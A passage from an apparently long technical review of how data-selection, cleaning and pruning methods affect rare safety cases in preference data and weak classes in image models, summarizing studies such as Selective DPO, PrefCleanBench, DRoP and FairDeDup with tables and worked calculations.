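This raised Mistral 7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% with ordinary DPO to 27.1%, and Llama 3 8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%. Wrong labels don't seem to be the main reason the hard pairs do harm. In a smaller dataset, reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs didn't prevent the harm, although the researchers found some wrong labels among the very hardest. Larger models could use more of the hard pairs. The best share of the data to keep was 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

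The loss probably also reflects how rare a pair is. A model that scores a pair about a polite email has already trained on thousands of similar pairs. If a hazard appears in only two pairs, the model that scores one has trained on the other only about half the time. It has had little chance to learn which answer is better, so the pair may look hard simply because it's rare.

Gao and colleagues didn't test safety, but their math results show how a specific skill can suffer while the average improves. After Selective DPO, Mistral solved 14.5% of the school math problems in GSM8K, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. They attribute the drop partly to the missing hard math pairs and partly to answers in the wrong format. When they kept 60% of the data instead of 50%, the score recovered to 28.6%. The other three models lost between 1 and 6 points.

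Pairs near the cutoff often had correct labels but required arithmetic or knowledge of a language such as Japanese or Filipino. Selective DPO may therefore also remove safety examples in languages the model handles less well.

### The case for ambiguous pairs

Other researchers recommend keeping pairs whose answers are close in quality. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) score all the answers to a prompt and calculate the average and variance of the scores. They drop the third of prompts with the highest variance, then keep the half of the remaining prompts with the highest average scores. With two answers, the variance is the square of half the gap between their scores, so this method selects pairs of good answers with similar scores.

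Llama 3 8B trained on this third of UltraFeedback with SimPO, a method related to DPO, won 25.2% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with 17.5% after training on all the data. The third with similar but poor answers gave only 5.2%, so a small gap alone was not enough. The advantage over the full dataset disappeared with DPO, where the selected third gave 17.7%, the full dataset 18.2% and a random third 13.5%.

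*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* goes further and keeps the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected answers, regardless of the answers' quality. A model already trained with DPO provides the scores. Negative gaps count as the smallest, so the rule first keeps pairs where this model disagrees with the label. If the model prefers the registration steps to the question about suicide, the rule favors keeping that pair. It will also keep pairs with wrong labels.

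The paper is one of the few that directly compare diversity selection with random selection on preference pairs and report safety separately. The researchers trained reward models on 10% subsets and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The table shows accuracy on its safety questions. DiverseEvol, a diversity method, selects examples unlike those already chosen.

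| Preference dataset | All data | Random 10% | DiverseEvol 10% | Smallest gaps 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 79.1% | 77.0% | 78.6% | 80.6% |
| Skywork | 80.1% | 77.8% | 80.3% | 84.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 74.2% | 73.8% | 73.0% | 76.3% |
| RLHFlow | 80.8% | 79.1% | 79.6% | 82.2% |

DiverseEvol did slightly better than random selection on three datasets and slightly worse on the fourth. There is no sign here that selecting for diversity seriously harms safety in general. Keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps did better than random selection on all four, by 2.5 to 6.6 points. But these results are averages over many hazards, and a language model trained on the same pairs might behave differently from a reward model.

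### Why the findings conflict

Several studies favor pairs with large preference gaps instead. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, report that pairs with large, consistent differences produce better reward models. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, trained on the 10% of UltraFeedback with the clearest preferences and improved AlpacaEval 2 results by 3 to 8 points over training on the full dataset. They argue that pairs with small gaps are more likely to be mislabeled.

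In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues separated difficulty from other factors by assuming a reward model that always gives the right score. Easier pairs, those with larger gaps between the two responses' scores, consistently trained better models, especially when the base model was small. The advantage remained when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset.

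This suggests that something else, possibly answer quality, contributed to the results of some studies that favor small gaps. RIP and the Alignment Data Map both require good answers as well as a small gap, and Lee and colleagues found that small gaps between poor answers helped far less.

Studies also measure the gap with different models. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between gaps from a separate reward model and gaps from a model trained with DPO, so a pair can be easy by one measure and hard by the other. Their solution is to convert each gap into a probability that the label is right, and combine the probabilities. Suppose a reward model gives a 90% probability that asking about suicide is the better answer, but a small DPO model misses the signs and gives 5%. The combined probability is:

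(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%

The filter would probably drop the pair, although one of the two models was confident and right.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* that a preference pair that helps one model can harm another. They measured a pair's influence by comparing the change it would make to the model with the average change that 3,000 validation pairs would make. Training on the middle third of pairs, ranked by influence, worked best. The top third made the models overfit, and the bottom third made them worse at ranking new pairs.

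An influence score like this could easily undervalue rare cases. If a hazard makes up 0.1% of the 3,000 validation pairs, only about 3 concern it, and they barely affect the average. A useful crisis pair might then fall in the bottom third because it does little for ordinary requests. A developer could reduce this by adding more crisis pairs to the validation set.

### Do safety pairs look like mistakes?

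Rare safety cases might score badly because annotators disagree about them. With three annotators and two options, the 61% agreement rate in BeaverTails means that all three agree on about 42% of pairs, so a filter requiring unanimity would drop the other 58%. But disagreement is common in general preference data too. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that a reward model's preference matched the label in only 70 to 80% of pairs in four open datasets. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that safety pairs are more disputed than others.

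Published reward gaps for safety pairs are hard to find, but RIP offers indirect evidence. Its gap rule, which drops prompts with large gaps, reduced the unsafe share from 12.27% to 8.07% when used alone. If the rule kept half the prompts, as the best version of RIP did, it kept about 33% of the unsafe ones and 52% of the rest. Openly dangerous requests therefore tended to have larger gaps than other prompts, perhaps because some of the 64 answers refused and others complied. They don't look ambiguous by this measure, so a rule that keeps large gaps might favor them. Disguised cases may have smaller gaps, because a reward model that misses the danger may score refusals and compliant answers similarly.

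Pairs with two harmful answers are more clearly at risk of removal. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared a filter that uses one language model as a judge with one that takes a majority vote among six reward models. When both answers encouraged harmful behavior, the single judge still had to choose one, so it agreed with the label and kept the pair about half the time. The six reward models tended to split, which made the filter more likely to remove the pair. Yeh and Li see this as an advantage, since neither answer is fit to imitate. But the filter also removes the prompt, and a developer could keep the hazard represented in the data by writing a good answer to it.

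### What PrefCleanBench measures

Yeh and Li's comparison is part of PrefCleanBench, a benchmark of 13 methods for cleaning preference data that covers four datasets, including HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained models on the original and cleaned data. GPT-4o judged how often the model trained on cleaned data beat or tied the one trained on the original data on 200 test prompts, and a separate reward model scored the answers. The table shows the average reward for Llama 3 8B trained with DPO.

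| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 6.32 |
| Remove pairs whose label most reward models dispute | 7.29 | 8.48 |
| Reverse the labels of those pairs | 7.01 | 3.18 |
| Remove only pairs whose label all six dispute | 6.28 | 3.27 |
| Remove prompts whose topic tags are already covered | 6.77 | 7.17 |

Removing the disputed pairs generally worked better than reversing their labels, partly because some of the labels were right. But the safety results are hard to interpret. Removing only the pairs disputed by all six reward models cut the PKU-SafeRLHF score by almost half, while removing every pair disputed by most of the models, including those same pairs, raised it by a third. Changes this large suggest that the score depends on much more than how accurately a method finds bad labels.

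The diversity filter in the last row raised the average reward on both datasets. It might keep a rare hazard that has its own tag, but it could easily drop the microchip conversation if its only tags were about pets and registration. PrefCleanBench doesn't compare the filter with a random subset of the same size, so the benefit may come partly from training on less data. In the RIP experiments, a similar filter lowered the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.4% to 40.1%, although it slightly improved two other benchmarks.

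Yeh and Li acknowledge that PrefCleanBench can't measure how many good pairs a method removes by mistake, because nobody knows which labels are correct. The benchmark also doesn't report results for separate hazards. If a hazard made up 0.1% of test prompts, a random sample of 200 prompts would have only an 18% chance of including at least one example of it.

Djuhera and colleagues combined prompt quality and reward scores to build UltraMix, a preference dataset that is 30% smaller than the best of its five sources and outperforms it on key benchmarks. They labeled pairs for safety but treated the distribution of those labels as having little impact. None of the 14 benchmarks they used tests how a model responds to a crisis or a dangerous request.

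### Keeping a separate safety set

Removing dangerous prompts from a helpfulness dataset may do little harm if the developer also trains on a separate safety dataset. It could even give safety more weight. For example, 500 safety pairs make up 2.4% of the data when combined with 20,000 other pairs, but 9.9% if RIP first reduces those 20,000 to 4,538. But if the developer combined the datasets before filtering, RIP would probably remove most of the safety pairs too.

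The safety dataset must also include harmless prompts that look dangerous. GPT-4 sometimes refuses harmless requests, so the prompts Yu and colleagues counted as unsafe probably include some. If RIP removes them and the safety dataset contains only requests the model should refuse, the model may refuse more harmless requests.

Disguised cases, like the conversation about the microchip, are the hardest to replace because developers won't get them by writing or searching for openly dangerous prompts. Such cases may appear only in the general data, where a score that doesn't reflect the danger could cause a correct label to be treated as an error.

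## What data pruning does to weak classes and small groups in image models

A filter's effect on a particular class is easier to measure in image datasets than in preference data, because most image datasets have a label for every picture, while preference datasets seldom have reliable labels for every hazard. A researcher can count how many cat pictures a filter keeps, then measure how well a model trained on the remaining pictures recognizes cats. Image researchers call the removal of examples "data pruning", and their methods include diversity filters and difficulty scores. None of the experiments below uses preference pairs, and nearly all use images.

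### A mild early result

Early evidence suggested that pruning barely harms weak classes. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) cut ImageNet, a set of more than a million photos in 1,000 classes, to 80% of its size in three ways. Two methods kept the images that were hardest for a model to learn. The third, a diversity filter, grouped the images with k-means and kept those farthest from their cluster centers. Across the 1,000 classes, models trained on the pruned sets were about as accurate as a model trained on the full set. The classes that were hardest before pruning lost very slightly more accuracy than the rest.

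However, the ImageNet experiments included a safeguard for small classes. Every pruning method tested, except random removal, made class sizes more unequal. Nearly all the images in some classes had low difficulty scores, while nearly all those in others had high ones, so any cutoff removed far more images from some classes than from others. The safeguard guaranteed each class at least half the images it would have had if every class had shrunk by the same fraction. For a class of 1,300 images and a cut to 80%, that floor is 520. Results were worse without it. The mild result therefore probably reflects light pruning with a safeguard, and a filter without one could do more damage.

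Sorscher and colleagues also found that keeping the hardest examples helps when data are plentiful but hurts when data are scarce. Examples of a rare hazard may be scarce even in a huge dataset, so a rule that suits ordinary pairs could be wrong for pairs about the hazard.

### A good average with whole classes missing

Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, measured the accuracy of the worst class directly. They compared random pruning with five other methods.

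| Method | Images it keeps |
|---|---|
| EL2N | Those with the largest prediction errors early in training |
| GraNd | Those that would change the model most early in training |
| Forgetting | Those the model most often gets right and later gets wrong |
| Dynamic Uncertainty | Those for which the model's confidence in the right answer varies most during training |
| CoreSet | Those that farthest-first (k-center) selection picks from the embeddings |

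The comparison covered ImageNet and three smaller datasets of low-resolution images: CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes). Within each smaller dataset, every class has the same number of images.

Dynamic Uncertainty had arguably the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but did very badly on every measure of differences between classes. When it kept 10% of CIFAR-100, it removed some classes entirely, whereas a random subset would have kept about 50 images per class. It tended to remove the most images from classes that were already difficult for the model. Each class is only 1% of CIFAR-100, so losing a few barely lowers average accuracy.

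None of the other methods, including k-center selection, which ignores class labels, protected weak classes well. EL2N and GraNd had the smallest differences between classes, followed closely by Forgetting. Several methods improved very slightly on the full dataset.

### Why equal class sizes can give unequal errors

Vysogorets and colleagues use a model with two classes to explain how pruning could help the weaker one. Each example is a single number. Class A follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and spread (standard deviation) 0.5, and class B has mean 1 and spread 1. A classifier chooses a cutoff t and assigns everything above it to B:

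error on A = Φ((−1 − t) / 0.5)

error on B = Φ((t − 1) / 1)

Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution below z. If the classes are equally large, the cutoff with the lowest average error is where their density curves cross, at about −0.17. This cutoff misclassifies 4.8% of A and 12.1% of B, an average of 8.5%. B has the higher error because it is wider, so more of it falls on the wrong side of the cutoff.

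The best cutoff for the worse class must give both classes the same error, because otherwise moving it a little would help whichever class was doing worse. It therefore lies the same number of spreads from each mean:

(t + 1) / 0.5 = (1 − t) / 1, so t = −1/3

This is 1.33 standard deviations from each class's mean, and the error is 9.1% on both classes. The average error rises by 0.6 points, while the worse class's error falls by 3.0 points.

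Training normally minimizes the average error, so a developer who wants the second cutoff has to change the class sizes. The cutoff with the lowest average error is where the following holds:

size of A × density of A at t = size of B × density of B at t

The density of a normal distribution is e^(−z²/2) / (spread × √(2π)), where z is the distance from the mean in spreads. At t = −1/3, z is the same for both classes, so everything cancels except the sizes and spreads:

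size of A / size of B = spread of A / spread of B = 0.5 / 1

The training set should therefore contain twice as many examples of B as of A. To halve a set with 200 examples of each, a developer would keep about 67 of A and 133 of B.

It also matters which examples are removed from each class. A filter that removes the most typical examples, those within a fixed distance of their class mean, removes more of A than of B, which moves the class sizes in the right direction. But it leaves all the examples near the cutoff, so the cutoff with the fewest errors doesn't move. Removing as many examples from each class as the filter did, but choosing them at random, does move that cutoff and helps the worse class.

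### Class quotas with random pruning

It is hard to measure spreads reliably in a real image model, so DRoP uses each class's error rate instead. In the two-class example, this would give B about 2.5 times as many examples as A, close to the ideal ratio of 2. The method trains a preliminary model on all the data, measures its error on each class with separate validation images, and sets the fraction of each class to keep:

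fraction of class k kept = d × error on class k / average error

Here d is the fraction of the whole dataset to keep, and the average error weights each class by its size. Suppose two classes have 500 images each and error rates of 10% and 40%. To keep half the data, DRoP keeps 20% of the easier class (100 images) and 80% of the harder one (400 images). To keep 80% of the data, the formula gives 128% for the harder class, so DRoP keeps all 500 of its images and 300 from the easier class. DRoP chooses images at random within each class.

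The table shows average accuracy followed by worst-class accuracy, in percent, after halving each dataset.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 92.8 / 84.8 | 70.0 / 35.8 | 61.6 / 17.8 |
| Random half | 89.6 / 80.1 | 64.8 / 30.1 | 53.6 / 10.0 |
| GraNd | 91.9 / 83.6 | 58.5 / 31.7 | 48.7 / 12.4 |
| Forgetting | 91.5 / 84.2 | 65.2 / 34.0 | 48.1 / 9.5 |
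| DRoP quotas, random within classes | 89.5 / 85.9 | 63.7 / 45.3 | 51.3 / 20.0 |

With DRoP's quotas, the worst class did better on half the data than on all of it, in all three datasets. Randomly removing half the data lowered worst-class accuracy by 5 to 8 points, even though each class kept about the same share, so having fewer examples can hurt by itself. The quotas didn't help when DRoP kept 80% of TinyImageNet, where worst-class accuracy was 16.9%, slightly lower than with the full dataset.

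Random choice within classes was a large part of the benefit on CIFAR-100. Combining the same quotas with GraNd's choice of images gave a worst-class accuracy of only 30.1%. The quotas also did better than keeping all the data and giving more weight to classes with high error rates, which raised worst-class accuracy by 5.7 points, compared with 9.5 for DRoP on half the data. So we can't assume that reweighting always works at least as well as deleting.

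Later work found that pruning by difficulty score can make existing imbalances worse. In *Non-Uniform Class-Wise Coreset Selection*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) made the class sizes in CIFAR-10 very unequal and removed the 20% of images with the highest EL2N scores. The majority class kept 91% of its images and the minority class only 58%. In a similarly imbalanced version of CIFAR-100, small classes tended to have higher difficulty scores. This supports the suspicion that Selective DPO, which drops the preference pairs a model finds hardest, would remove some pairs simply because they are rare.

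Hassan, Khare and Paik (2026), in *RCAP*, avoid permanent deletion by choosing a new subset for each pass over the data. The number of images from each class is proportional to:

√(class's share of the data × class's total loss)

An image left out of one pass can be used in a later one. The method favors images with high losses but caps those losses to keep mislabeled images from dominating. It had better worst-group accuracy than the other pruning methods at every pruning rate. On unbalanced datasets, training on 10% of the data per pass improved results by more than 1% over training on all of it. The method saves computation, but it wouldn't help a developer who filters prompts to save on annotation, because every example needs a label from the start.

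### Small groups inside a class

A disguised crisis is more like an unusual member of a class than a separate class. The closest image test is Waterbirds, where a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a model can do well on average by using only the background. Such a model misclassifies a duck in a forest, much as a model might treat the microchip conversation as an ordinary question about pets.

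In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested pruning on Waterbirds and nine other datasets with misleading clues of this kind, including two text datasets. They kept the classes balanced and measured accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land. The table shows results for four of the datasets with 40% of the data kept.

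| Dataset | Random | Farthest from cluster center | Hardest (EL2N) | Easiest (EL2N) | Equal groups, random within each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 50.9% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
| CelebA (hair in photos of faces) | 58.9% | 41.7% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 71.1% |
| CivilComments (text) | 77.4% | 77.8% | 63.0% | 43.2% | 72.0% |
| MultiNLI (text) | 60.5% | 55.2% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 57.6% |

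One diversity filter keeps the images or texts farthest from their cluster centers. It did worse than random selection on seven of the ten datasets, better on two and equally well on one. Removal of the small groups didn't seem to be the cause. On the more realistic datasets, an example's distance from its cluster center gave almost no information about whether it belonged to a small group. In a set of city scenes with cars, subsets chosen this way had nearly the same mix of groups as a random subset, but worst-group accuracy was 42%, compared with 52% for random selection. Counting the examples kept from each group would therefore not have revealed the loss.

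Making the groups equal in size gave better results than random selection on seven datasets, but not on either of the text datasets. Dharmasiri and colleagues also found that in very small subsets with equal groups, choosing the hardest examples from each group gave worse results than choosing at random. This agrees with DRoP's results on choosing images within classes.

### Deduplicating LAION-400M

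The main test of how semantic deduplication affects smaller groups uses demographic groups, which also cut across classes. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) used SemDeDup to halve LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images. They then trained two models to match images with captions, one on the full data and one on the half. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. The right class was among the top five guesses 89.7% of the time for the model trained on half the data, compared with 89.9% for the model trained on all of it.

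The researchers then used FACET, a set of photos of people in 52 occupations and other roles, with labels for apparent gender, skin tone and age. For each role, they measured the gap between two groups in how often the model recognized that role. A gap of 0.30 means 30 percentage points. The last column of the table shows the results for their modified version of SemDeDup.

| Gap in recognition | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
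|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, average role | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| Gender, worst role | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| Skin tone, average role | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| Skin tone, worst role | 0.354 | 0.342 | 0.320 |
| Middle-aged and younger, average role | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Middle-aged and younger, worst role | 0.268 | 0.230 | 0.225 |
| Middle-aged and older, average role | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.087 |
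| Middle-aged and older, worst role | 0.252 | 0.248 | 0.153 |

SemDeDup increased the gender gaps, reduced the age gaps, and had a mixed effect on the skin tone gaps. Gender imbalance also rose in the results of a separate test that searched for faces matching captions such as "a photo of a smart person".

It isn't clear how much of the change came from deduplication. The experiment had no model trained on a random half of the data for comparison, and the model trained on the deduplicated half was trained for half as many steps. The tables give no error ranges, so some of the smaller changes may be noise.

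LAION-400M has no demographic labels, so Slyman and colleagues deduplicated the FACET photos to see which groups lost images. The share of people not labeled masculine fell only from 32.92% to 31.91%, averaged over ten runs, so their images were kept at about 95% of the rate for everyone else. The drop was consistent across runs but small. At that ratio, halving a pool with 100 rare pairs would leave about 48 of them instead of 50.

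### Choosing copies by prototype

FairDeDup changes only which copy SemDeDup keeps. It works as follows:

1. The developer lists groups to protect in ordinary words. Slyman and colleagues used 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity.
2. The program embeds several captions for each group, such as "A photo of a" followed by the group's name, and averages them into a prototype.
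3. Within each cluster, it tracks how similar the images it has kept are to each prototype, on average.
4. For each set of near-duplicates, it finds the prototype with the lowest average so far, and keeps the image most similar to it.

This takes little work, because nobody has to label any images and the selection took about an hour on a computer with 32 processors. It brought the worst gender gap to 0.298, slightly below the gap with the full data. But in the labeled photos, the gender share recovered only to 32.29%, which made up a little over a third of the loss, and the average gap between middle-aged and younger people was larger than with either the full data or SemDeDup.

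The method still keeps only one image from each set of near-duplicates, so it can't keep images of two people from different groups if it treats those images as duplicates. It also balances each cluster separately, so if k-means puts male and female dancers in different clusters, there is little to balance in either. Slyman and colleagues chose to balance within clusters because balancing across them could let extra female nurses make up for missing female doctors. The prototypes also inherit the embedding model's biases, and the test labels record how annotators perceived people, which may differ from how those people identify.

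Slyman and colleagues say the method could use prototypes for subjects other than people. For preference data, a prototype such as "a user who may be suicidal" would probably help retain explicit statements of distress. It would help less with disguised cases such as the microchip conversation.

### Why one unusual example can matter

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a theoretical reason why removing a few odd examples to clean a dataset can do a lot of harm. He treats a class as a mixture of many distinct subgroups, such as different species of bird seen from different angles. A few subgroups are common, but the rare ones together make up a large part of the data. He assumes that a model may not handle a subgroup well until it has trained on at least one example from it.

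In a dataset of n examples, some subgroups will appear exactly once. If such a subgroup makes up about 1/n of all cases, learning its one example improves the model's answers to every future case like it. If the subgroup is far rarer, learning the example has almost no effect on overall accuracy. It's impossible to tell from a single example how common its subgroup is, so a model can't reliably learn the useful examples without also learning the useless ones. For one typical long-tailed distribution, with 50,000 possible subgroups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subgroup. A model that failed to learn them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

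Feldman defines how much a model memorizes an example as:

P(right on the example, after training with it) − P(right on the example, after training without it)

A high value means that the model doesn't learn the right answer from the rest of the data. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the data, and estimated each image's value by comparing the models trained with it to those trained without it. About 32% of the images had a value of at least 0.3. Removing these images reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. They were a mix of unusual and mislabeled images, as the theory predicts.

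Feldman and Zhang also found 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, for which including one particular training image of the same class raised the chance of a right answer by at least 15 percentage points. For 1,298 of them, only one training image had such an effect. The training and test images in these pairs usually looked alike. If a filter deleted that training image, the model would get the matching test image wrong more often.

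In a pool of 100,000 preference pairs, a situation that makes up 1 in 100,000 cases has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once and a 37% chance of not appearing at all. If it appears once, keeping a random half of the pool has a 50% chance of removing it. Farthest-first selection might keep it, but would keep junk pairs too.

It is uncertain how well this theory applies to preference data. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tests it on language tasks, but the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets. The survey also warns that memorizing can do harm when many labels are wrong. In Feldman's model, the benefit of learning a single example scales with the margin between the probability that its label is right and the probability of the next most likely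 label. If an annotator picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, the margin is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so learning a lone pair brings only 40% of the benefit it would with a certain label.

How well a model handles a disguised case may also depend on more than one example. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of their features. So a model might handle the microchip conversation by combining what it learned from pairs about veiled goodbyes with what it learned from pairs about giving away pets. If so, deleting either kind of pair could harm its answers to conversations that never appeared in the data.

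### From image classes to hazards

Most of the groups in these experiments are much more common than a hazard that makes up 0.1% of preference data. The gender minorities in FACET are about a third of the people, the exceptions in Waterbirds are about 5% of the images, and each CIFAR-100 class is 1%. Even the toy test in *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026), which is specifically about a small minority, sets it at 1%. An ImageNet class is about 0.1% of its dataset, but it typically has more than 1,000 images, and the other classes are about as small. A hazard with 100 pairs out of 100,000 has far fewer examples, and many of the other pairs belong to much larger groups.

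Deduplication changed the gender shares in FACET only slightly, but it may affect hazards more. Men and women appear in many of the same roles and settings, so deduplication removes images of both at similar rates. It could, however, remove most of the crisis prompts written from one template.

Losing every example of a class probably harms an image classifier more than losing every example of a hazard harms a language model. A classifier that never trains on pictures of otters cannot learn when to answer "otter", but a language model has already read about suicide and poisons before preference training begins, and it may apply what it learns from one danger to another. Sorscher and colleagues found that an extensively pretrained image model could match its usual accuracy on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning on only 10% of the data. Model size may help too. In the DRoP experiments, a model with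 125 million parameters did almost 10 points better on the worst CIFAR-100 class than one with 20 million when both trained on the full dataset.

Error rates are also harder to use for hazards than for image classes. With only 10 test cases for a hazard and a true error rate of 40%, the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 70%, and DRoP's quota would vary just as much. A high error rate might also come from disagreement among annotators, and the quota would then keep more of the least reliable pairs.

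## What selected alignment data does to the safety of language models

Studies of language models usually report how often a model refuses dangerous requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and how often an attack gets a harmful answer out of it. By these measures, selecting alignment data for variety has done little or no harm on average. In the most relevant test on preference pairs, it made models much safer than random selection did. But each measure combines many hazards, and most of the test prompts ask for something plainly harmful. Unlike image studies, these studies seldom report results for the class where a model does worst.

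### Refusals after training on equal amounts of data

In *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026) compared diversity-based selection with a random baseline in supervised fine-tuning. Their pool held about 300,000 instructions with answers, including general conversation, math, programming, advice and refusals of unsafe requests. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B three times for each method, using the same settings and subsets with equal numbers of tokens.

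"Online" means the program scores examples during training. Loss-based selection picks answers that the current model predicts poorly. Quality-based selection picks clear, complete answers, as rated by a judge, a reward model or simple rules. Diversity-based selection picks examples spread across the embeddings, for example by using clusters or farthest-first selection. The table shows results for subsets with 10% of the pool's tokens. Alignment-Aware Selection (AAS) is the researchers' own method for limiting unwanted changes.

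| Selection | Task score | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% |
| Loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% |
| Quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% |
| AAS | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% |

Of the three ordinary methods, diversity-based selection changed refusals least. Its model refused both harmful and harmless requests slightly more often than the model trained on random data. Loss-based selection led to fewer refusals of harmful requests and more refusals of harmless ones than random selection, although it improved the task score by 2.9 points. Quality-based selection gave the highest refusal rate on harmful requests, but over-refusal rose by half. All three methods improved task scores, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the changes in refusals.

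The differences for diversity-based selection are too small to rely on, partly because it isn't clear how much the refusal rates vary between training runs. The results table gives a margin of error only for the task scores. Zeng and colleagues also calculate a drift score over eight behaviors, which divides each change by its run-to-run spread under random selection:

drift = √(sum over behaviors of ((result − random result) / spread)²)

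Loss-based selection has a drift score of 0.42, and its refusal rate on harmful requests is 4.3 points below that of random selection. The formula can give 0.42 only if the spread in that rate is at least 4.3 / 0.42, or about 10 points. With a spread that large, even the 4.3-point difference could be due to chance. If the spread is smaller, the published scores must include some further scaling. The drift scores are therefore useful for ranking the methods, but not for judging whether any single difference is real.

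### What the subsets contained

To explain the changes, the researchers labeled traits of the examples, such as whether the answer is a refusal, and calculated:

enrichment ratio = trait's share of the subset / trait's share of the pool

This is the retention rate of examples with the trait divided by the retention rate of the whole pool. Random selection gives a ratio of 1 on average.

| Selection | Long answers | Refusals | Agreement with the user's premise |
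|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Loss | 1.42 | 1.25 | 1.31 |
| Quality | 1.68 | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| AAS | 1.12 | 1.05 | 1.04 |

Zeng and colleagues argue that these ratios predict which way a model's behavior will change. This works for quality-based selection, which chose more refusals and produced a model that refused more. It works less well for loss-based selection, which also chose more refusals but produced a model that refused fewer harmful requests. The kind of refusal probably matters, since the researchers suggest that high-loss examples may include ambiguous safety cases and uncommon forms of refusal, and a model could learn the wrong boundary from those. Counting refusals before and after filtering would not have revealed the problem.

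A ratio near 1 for all refusals is also weak evidence of how well the subset covers one rare hazard. Suppose 30,000 of the 300,000 examples are refusals, and 300 of those concern the hazard. A random tenth of the pool would contain about 3,000 refusals, 30 of them about the hazard. At a ratio of 1.03, the diversity-based subset would contain 3,090 refusals, but the number about the hazard could be 6 or 60.

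Labeling the hazard separately would help, but the labels would have to be very accurate. The researchers correct their ratios for labeling errors, which they estimate from a few hundred human-labeled examples per family of traits. If the hazard makes up 0.1% of the data and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of everything else, a developer who estimates that error rate as 0.9% would get a corrected share of 0.2%, twice the true value.

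The paper's theory also suggests why losing a rare hazard would hardly affect average behavior. If examples in the same category push a model in similar directions, the change from one training step is at most roughly proportional to:

sum over categories of |share in the subset − share in a random subset| × strength of the category's push

If a hazard makes up 0.1% of the data, the difference can't exceed 0.001 even if the filter deletes every example of it. Deleting them would barely change the model's average refusal rate, unless those examples had far more influence on it than others. Answers about the hazard itself could still change a lot, because they may depend mainly on those few examples.

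Stricter filtering had larger effects. The drift for diversity-based selection was 0.28 when it kept 1% of the pool, 0.23 at 5%, 0.19 at 10% and 0.15 at 25%. The ranking of the methods was the same at every subset size. A developer who only halves a dataset should expect a milder change, although the experiments didn't include subsets that large.

### Keeping the original mix of traits

AAS starts from an ordinary score, such as quality, and subtracts a penalty when the subset's mix of traits differs from the pool's. It chooses the subset that maximizes:

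sum of scores + λ × coverage − ρ × sum over traits of (share in subset − share in pool)²

λ and ρ set the weights of coverage and balance. The program adds one example at a time and lowers the scores of candidates whose traits are already too common in the subset. With quality as the starting score, AAS kept nearly all of the gain in task score and reduced over-refusal from 14.4% to 10.5%.

Balancing topics was the least effective part of the method. Alone, it reduced the drift of quality-based selection from 0.36 to 0.29, while balancing refusals reduced it to 0.18 and balancing everything to 0.13. So a subset can have the same mix of topics as the pool and still change how a model refuses.

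AAS would probably not protect a rare hazard, even if a developer added it to the list of traits, because AAS squares the change in each trait's share, which makes small shares almost irrelevant. If long answers rise from 20% of the data to 22%, the penalty is 0.02², or 0.0004. Losing every example of a hazard with a 0.1% share adds only 0.001², or 0.000001, which is 400 times smaller. Dividing each squared change by the trait's share of the pool would bring the penalties to 0.002 and 0.001. But even if the shares matched perfectly, selecting a tenth of the pool would keep only about 30 of the hazard's 300 examples.

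### A test on preference pairs

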